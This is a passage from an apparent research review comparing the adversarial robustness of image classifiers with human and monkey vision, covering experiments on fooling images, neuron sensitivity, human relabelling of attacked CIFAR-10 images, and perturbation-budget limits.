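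Zhou and Firestone ran eight experiments, most with 200 participants recruited online. In seven of them, they told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures and asked them to guess its answer. In the other, they asked "What is this?" Participants had no time limit. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of participants who did better than chance. This ranged from 81% to 98%.

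Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this measure greatly exaggerated the agreement. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, a person guessing at random matches the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network above chance, along with half of those with exactly one match. By this method, 45% of participants would appear to agree with the network even if they all guessed at random. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the network agreed.

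| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
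| Patterns like television static, eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered surfaces, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both measures show agreement above chance, but in the two experiments with 48 labels, people disagreed with the network about 90% of the time. Each of the 335 participants in those experiments agreed with it on fewer than half of the pictures.

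Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people's remaining agreement with a network came from educated guesses. The network labelled one picture of a glowing orange curve "volcano", which may be the only option that fits if the others are random. The researchers instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, all of which could also contain such a shape. Across ten pictures with four options each, average agreement was 28.5%, compared with 49.8% for random options and 25% for chance. The network had chosen its label with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 classes, including these alternatives.

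The researchers picked the competing labels to make the task difficult, so 28.5% is no more typical than 49.8%. The choice of images also affected agreement. For the same ten classes, people agreed with the network well above chance on the fooling images that most resembled the class, and below chance on those that resembled it least. With new static-like patterns made to fool two ImageNet networks, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

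These results show at most a bias in forced choices, and the size of that bias depends on the options offered. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing; a cloud can look like a dog without looking to be one. Similarly, people can see why a network might label a pattern a pinwheel without mistaking it for one themselves.

They also doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the well-known altered image of a panda. They thought people may resist such faint changes because of the limits of human eyesight, in which case we could learn little from it about how the brain recognises objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can see but ignore. Poor eyesight may protect people from some attacks, but it cannot explain why the colour and pose attacks fail.

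### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Recording from neurons avoids the problem of answer options. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, attacked 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that supports object recognition. They measured how far a perturbation could move the response r of each site:

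sensitivity at ε = average over images of max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| / σ

where the perturbation δ has an L2 size of at most ε, and σ is the normal variation of the site's response across unaltered images. Dividing by σ allows a comparison with the units of an artificial network, whose responses have no natural scale.

The researchers could not compute a gradient for the monkey's brain, so they built a network that predicted the brain's responses and attacked the network instead. Over six days, they repeatedly showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for 100 milliseconds each and retrained the network on the new recordings. For alterations with an L2 size of 1, the attack's effect grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last, so a poor model of the brain would have made the neurons look much more robust than they were.

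The monkey's neurons were about ten times less sensitive than units near the output of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of two adversarially trained networks. The networks faced white-box attacks, while the attack on the neurons relied on an imperfect model of them. The comparison therefore favours the neurons, whose true sensitivity can only be higher than measured.

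The neurons responded to perturbations with an L2 size of 1, which is smaller than turning a single pixel from black to white (1.73). At size 10, pictures from the class a site normally responded to least produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the class it normally responded to most.

The monkey may still have seen the same object, because recognition depends on many neurons together and the attack could change one site's response without changing others. The altered pictures also usually did not look like the class that the site responds to most strongly. The experiment measured none of the three effects on perception, but it removes one reason for believing in immunity, the idea that neurons this late in the visual pathway would filter out small perturbations.

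The result also suggests that adversarially trained networks are better guides to the brain's weaknesses than ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar difference when the two kinds of network are used to model human brain scans.

### Perturbations that change what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested this idea on people. They computed perturbations using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three trained to resist attacks with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask afterwards, and chose among nine animal classes such as dog, bird and crab.

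The ordinary network's perturbations had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from the network trained with a budget of 3 and had an L2 size of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance.

As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended part of a real photograph of the target animal into the image, up to the same L2 size. This did not move people's answers towards the target, so the size of the change alone cannot explain the result. To correct for random answers, they also mixed in simple trials with circles and triangles and measured how often each participant pressed the wrong button.

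Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a stable change in the object people see. The effect hardly varied between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds, so it does not seem to depend on interrupting the brain's processing. The demonstration is still incomplete, because participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not answer "a strange-looking dog", and even 800 milliseconds is a limited viewing time. Letting people name the objects freely, with as much time as they wanted, would provide better evidence.

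The perturbations were also large by the standards of attacks on classifiers. An L2 size of 30, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, changes each pixel value by about 20/255. It is almost five times 6.1, the largest L2 size that a budget of 4/255 allows. Gaziv and colleagues call it small because people's answers withstand random noise of that size, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically 130 apart.

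They estimate that images altered using the most effective network first shifted people's answers clearly towards a chosen class when the change reached a size of about 9. This number is uncertain because their scores for some other networks exceed the test's stated range. If it is roughly right, the size of change usually allowed on ImageNet is too small for this attack to steer people reliably, although it is enough to fool most undefended classifiers.

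Perturbations also had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as an adversarially trained network's. That network had the same design as the one used to compute the attack but a different random initialization, so neither it nor the participants faced a white-box attack. The attack was still better suited to the network than to people, so people may be more sensitive than these results show, and the factor of two could shrink with a better model of human vision. Individuals may also differ. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) explores this with images that are made on networks' decision boundaries and meant to look different to different people.

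These pictures may not fool people at all. The attack may have turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a bird, which would make "bird" a reasonable answer. When the same method was applied to pure noise instead of a photograph, people chose the target class 70% of the time, so a perturbation of this size can evidently add recognisable features of an animal by itself. If most people no longer see the original animal in a picture, it would not be a valid adversarial image.

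On either reading, some changes of this size alter people's answers, and they would also alter the answers of a classifier with human-like vision. The results are still consistent with people being much more robust than classifiers to small perturbations. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations generated using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people even at an L2 size of 30, while much smaller ones are enough to make the network misclassify images.

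## Human performance as a yardstick for robustness

Many researchers treat human vision as the level of robustness that machines should reach. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue for this comparison in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. On tasks such as Go and the classification of ordinary photographs, machines score about as well as people or better, so the scores no longer show how the two differ. Under attack, however, a classifier with better-than-human accuracy can fall to the level of random guessing, far below the least informed person. Carlini and colleagues take this to suggest that people and machines make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Robustness would then measure a kind of progress that accuracy misses, which they call "orthogonal to performance".

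The argument requires only a large difference between people and classifiers under comparable attacks. People don't have to be immune, and Carlini and colleagues mention that people with little time to look appear vulnerable to some attacks. The difference is clear at small perturbation budgets. In experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues, people who classified altered pictures one at a time made few errors even at 16/255, while most undefended ImageNet networks fail on nearly every image at 4/255.

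Linsley and colleagues found that fooling more accurate networks tends to take larger changes to the image, so calling accuracy and robustness "orthogonal" is too strong if it means unrelated. But a network can have high accuracy and no robust accuracy at all, so one score can't be used in place of the other.

It is harder to say what score counts as human level. RobustBench keeps the original label for every attacked image, which implies a target of 100%. That target is right only if people would still give every attacked image its original label.

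### A predicted ceiling on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which also produced the CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy. They first asked how far larger networks and more data could raise that figure. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters against attacks, using 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted a formula to the results:

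loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last term, E, stays constant, so it limits what scaling can achieve.

The quality of the synthetic images also matters. For a hypothetical generator whose images match the statistics of real CIFAR-10 photographs, the fit gives A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255:

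accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

With infinite data and an infinitely large network, the loss is 0.48 and the accuracy is about 90%.

The 90% ceiling is uncertain. An alternative formula in the same paper gives E = 0.52 and a ceiling of about 87%. The 90% figure also assumes perfect synthetic images. For one of the best generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used, E is about 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%.

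They estimate that reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, even with unlimited data. That is several hundred million times the computation used for the 73.71% network, and it would take 25,000 of the most powerful AI processors of the time about 3,000 years. According to the formula, the most efficient use of that computation would be to train a network with trillions of parameters on tens of trillions of images, each 32 pixels wide.

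The estimate extrapolates about nine powers of ten beyond the training runs used for the fit, so even its order of magnitude is uncertain. It also assumes current methods and one family of networks. I read it as evidence that scaling up these methods alone is impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs more efficient training algorithms and better network designs.

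### Three people relabel the attacked images

The "human performance" in this estimate is also about 90%, and it comes from a small experiment. Under AutoAttack, the best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people assigned the attacked version of each of these images to one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same with the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a vision-language system, was a fourth rater for the attacked images.

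On average, a person gave the original label for about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images, or 64%. Nobody looked at the 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all of those right, which gives

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same calculation for GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the images right, gives 85.31%.

The attack explains only some of the human errors. The raters' accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so they must have got roughly 300 to 400 of the unaltered images wrong, at least 30% as many as they got wrong under attack. The sample contains a disproportionate number of difficult images because the network's 2,629 failures include the roughly 630 of 10,000 test images that it gets wrong without any attack.

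Bartoldson and colleagues then separated valid images from invalid ones, in which the labelled object is no longer recognisable. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. About 39% of the invalid images were deceptive, meaning the network and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer. In one example, an attacked image of a horse looks like a different animal. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

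Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is

7,371 / (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 / 9,273 = 79.49%

| | All 10,000 images | Without the 727 invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Gap | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

The correction raises human accuracy as much as the network's, so it does not narrow the gap between them. Part of the human gain is automatic, because the raters' own answers determined which images were removed.

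The design has other limits. Only three people took part, all of them members of the research team. The assumption about the 7,371 unseen images can only raise the human score, since people may fail on some images that the network got right. Most importantly, AutoAttack optimised the images against the network, not the people. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that their figures do not show how people would perform if they were the target.

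The human score also depends on which network the attacker used. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations mislead people more when they come from adversarially trained networks, so images that defeat a more robust network could lower the human score further. Applying the correction to another network therefore requires relabelling that network's own attacked images.

Bartoldson and colleagues see the close match between the 90% ceiling and the 90.46% human score as support for both. The match may be partly luck, because each figure depends heavily on the choices behind it. There is better evidence that invalid images exist, because people confidently named the wrong object in many of them. To score 100% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a classifier would have to label as horses some pictures that people see as dogs.

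Training may have the same problem. In one example, the ten-step attack used for training turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network still had to learn the label "horse".

### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

A network could come close to the human score at a fixed perturbation budget and still classify other images quite differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make pairs of classifiers disagree. They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformer-based, with robust accuracies between 42.2% and 62.3% at a budget of 4/255.

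The images came from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers and a mixture of class names into a picture. For each image, a search program adjusted BigGAN's inputs to minimise

−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁(A | x) is the probability that one classifier gives to class A for image x, and p₂(B | x) is the probability that the other gives to class B. The sum is small only if both classifiers are confident of different answers. The classes were eight easily distinguished ones, such as lion, golden retriever and race car. With six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images.

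Reznik and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and showed each of them 168 images. Participants chose between the two classes with no time limit and stated how confident they were. Ten people judged each image.

| Comparison | Agreement with individual people's choices |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images designed to divide them | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
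| The four networks, on images designed to divide other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| One person with another | 81.3% |

In the top row, the average agreement across the four networks has to be 50%, because the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers and a person must choose one of them. But one network could have matched people most of the time while the others fell below 50%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated participants who shared one network's preferences, and that network then scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The finding is therefore that none of the four networks was closer to human judgement than the others.

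Human uncertainty does not explain the result. Each network matched people's answers only about half the time, even on images where all ten people agreed or where people said they were certain.

The 17 further networks are a fairer test, because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or select the images. They agreed with people 14 points less often than people agreed with one another. But the images were designed to divide robust ImageNet networks, which these 17 also are, and were not selected to divide people. Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of photographs that one network fails on shows how much this kind of selection can lower the scores of similar networks. The 14-point gap therefore doesn't measure how often people and networks disagree on ordinary photographs.

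Among the 17 networks, neither clean accuracy nor robust accuracy was significantly correlated with agreement with people. With so few networks, the test could have missed a moderate correlation, but there is no sign that a higher robustness score brings a network closer to human judgement. The study included no undefended ImageNet networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training had helped. In earlier work on digits and CIFAR-10 that Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

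### Why a small budget says little about the rest of the image space

Adversarial training constrains a network only near its training photographs. Suppose a photograph of a lion and one of a golden retriever are an L2 distance of 130 apart, which Gaziv and colleagues give as typical for ImageNet. Gradually blending one into the other traces a straight line between them. A budget of 4/255 allows changes of L2 size up to 6.1, so training covers at most the first and last 6.1 units of the line. It does not directly penalise the network for any answer on the remaining 90% or more.

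Two networks can therefore be equally robust around every photograph and still switch from "lion" to "retriever" at very different points between a photograph of a lion and one of a retriever. Adversarial training gives a network no direct information about where people switch. Reznik and colleagues did not restrict their images to ones close to photographs, so the disagreements they found do not contradict the networks' robustness scores.

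If adversarial examples disappear only when every image that fools a classifier also fools people, then robust accuracy at one small budget is an incomplete test, because a network could pass it and still make mistakes on larger changes that no person would make. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, which might constrain their answers on images that differ more from the original photographs. Networks of this kind predicted human answers better on digits and CIFAR-10, but no one has yet tested the approach at the scale of ImageNet.

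### Nobody can run a white-box attack on a person

Carlini and colleagues argue that a robustness test should give the attacker full knowledge of the system. They say this holds for every purpose, including measuring the gap between people and machines, because each depends on the system's greatest vulnerability. No such test exists for people, who have been tested only with transfer attacks.

Transfer attacks can make a fragile system look robust. Nakkiran's altered images almost always fooled the network they were designed for but rarely fooled a newly trained one. Judged only by those images, the new network would have seemed almost immune, although a direct attack would presumably have fooled it as easily as the first. People may also have weaknesses that transfer attacks miss. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each biological visual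 system may have its own adversarial examples, which stay hidden because nobody can target an individual observer.

Testing people on many pictures can still miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a good attack might find one directly. A person can judge perhaps 500 pictures in an experiment. If that person failed on one picture in a thousand, the experiment would have a 61% chance of revealing no failures.

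One way to make the comparison fairer is to attack the networks as people are attacked, only by transfer, with images computed on a different network. People still do better, as experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues and by Gaziv and colleagues showed. But an attack computed on one network is better suited to another network than to a brain, so these results don't show that people are more robust in general.

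Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came closer to attacking individual people. They generated handwritten digits on the boundary between two classes for a network, such as a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7. They asked 400 people to classify 500 of these digits each, and kept 116,715 answers from the 246 people who passed an attention check. Training networks on everyone's answers made them about 20% more accurate at predicting people's choices. Further training on one person's answers added about 5%, and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

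Wei and colleagues then used the personal models of two people to create digits that the two should read differently. They report that these digits made the pairs disagree significantly more often than a random baseline did. This is still far from a white-box attack, since a gain of 5% suggests that the personal models capture only a little of what is peculiar to each person. An adversarial example also needs a clear original whose correct label survives the change, and these digits had none because they were ambiguous by design.

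Human accuracy in these comparisons is always an upper limit, because the attacks are not aimed at people. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, people scored about 90% against an attack aimed at something else, while the network scored 74% against an attack aimed at it. An unknown part of the 17-point gap comes from that difference.

### Pixel budgets do not follow what people see

The comparison also depends on how one measures the size of a change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. A change of L2 size 19 is enough to replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier should respond to the pineapple and ignore the noise, but any L2 limit that allows one also allows the other. L-infinity size has the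 same weakness. They cite a result in which a patterned change of 16/255 makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

A better distance measure would put any two images with the same correct label closer together than any two with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. With it, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image, because the closest example would always have the correct label. We therefore can't expect a simple formula to fix the problem in advance.

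Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel budgets are a very limited model of real attacks, but defend them as a useful test for fragility. A network that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too, though passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness.

The objection is more serious for some datasets and budgets than for others. Replacing the goldfinch took a change about three times as large as the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows on a 224-by-224-pixel image. Invalid images should be rarer in ImageNet at 4/255 than in CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues say the effect of such images on other benchmarks still needs study. The 29% of ImageNet photographs on which the best robust network fails at 4/255 could therefore include a few where the network's new answer is reasonable.

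### Classifiers that ignore too much

Robustness can also go too far. If a change turns a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers "3", it has made a mistake that a standard robustness test would count as a success. Tramèr and colleagues call such an image an invariance adversarial example. It meets three conditions:

- the classifier gives the altered image the same label as the original
- people give it a different label
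- the change is within the budget

Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image that alters its correct label. A classifier trained to ignore all changes up to some limit above ε* learns to ignore some that alter the correct label. If the limit is smaller, the classifier may still react to changes above it that leave the correct label the same. Since ε* differs from image to image, no single limit avoids both problems.

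Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. For each digit, a program searched for the most similar training image of another class, after trying small shifts and rotations, and altered the digit to look more like that image, within the allowed amount of change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mix of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

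With an L-infinity budget of 0.4, or 40% of the range from black to white, the program changed the label of 37% of its digits, and the researcher working by hand changed the label of 88%. The next table shows how often three classifiers gave the new label to digits the program had successfully changed.

| L-infinity budget | Undefended ResNet-18 | Trained against PGD at 0.3 | Binary-ABS, another robust classifier |
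|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The undefended network agreed with people far more often than either robust network, although there were few images and the PGD-trained network was not designed to resist changes of 0.4.

One classifier was proved to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 altered digits, but people now labeled many of those digits differently, and the classifier agreed with them on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same even when the image has changed enough that the label should change too.

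A classifier can be this insensitive and still score well on ordinary test digits because the test contains few of the in-between shapes that would reveal this. It can also rely on features that survive large changes but have little to do with what makes a digit an 8, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

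A budget of 0.4 is about 25 times the usual 4/255 on ImageNet, so these results don't show that today's robust ImageNet networks are too insensitive to image changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect this problem to appear in other tasks as networks become more robust, and the deceptive images that Bartoldson and colleagues found suggest that it is already close to appearing on CIFAR-10. If the budget is large enough to change what people see, the best possible score is below 100%, and a network that exceeds the human score may be further from human vision than one that matches it.

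### What a fair comparison would require

People would first have to judge a random sample of all the attacked images, including those the network got right. These judges should come from outside the research team and see altered and unaltered pictures mixed together, without knowing which are which. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) used some of these precautions to check 5,400 attacked images. Three annotators judged each image without knowing the type of attack, the expected label or the classifiers' answers. They chose from four options in random order: the original subject, the attacker's target and two unrelated classes. Individual annotators chose the original subject more than 99.7% of the time.

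However, having only four options makes the task easy, and people cannot answer "something else". Letting them name the object freely, or reject all the labels, would reveal ambiguous images that a forced choice hides. When people choose from a list, the classifier should choose from the same list. Zimmerli and colleagues, for example, restricted their models to the ten classes that their human participants could choose from.

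The scoring should count two kinds of error, those where the classifier changes its answer and people don't, and those where people change theirs and the classifier doesn't. It should cover a range of perturbation budgets, because a single budget may be too small to show the second kind or so large that it produces many invalid images. Because people also disagree with one another, a classifier's agreement with individuals should be compared with the agreement between individuals, as Reznik and colleagues did, and not with a perfect score.

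Equal access is the hardest condition to meet, because nobody can give an attacker a person's equivalent of network weights. An experimenter could instead restrict the attacker's access to the network. They could record 500 answers each from a person and a classifier, train a separate model to imitate each, and use those models to design attacks on the originals. This would underestimate the fragility of both, because it would measure only the weaknesses that 500 answers reveal. But the attacker's knowledge of the classifier's weights could no longer explain any remaining gap in robustness, although the model imitating the classifier might still be more accurate than the one imitating the person.
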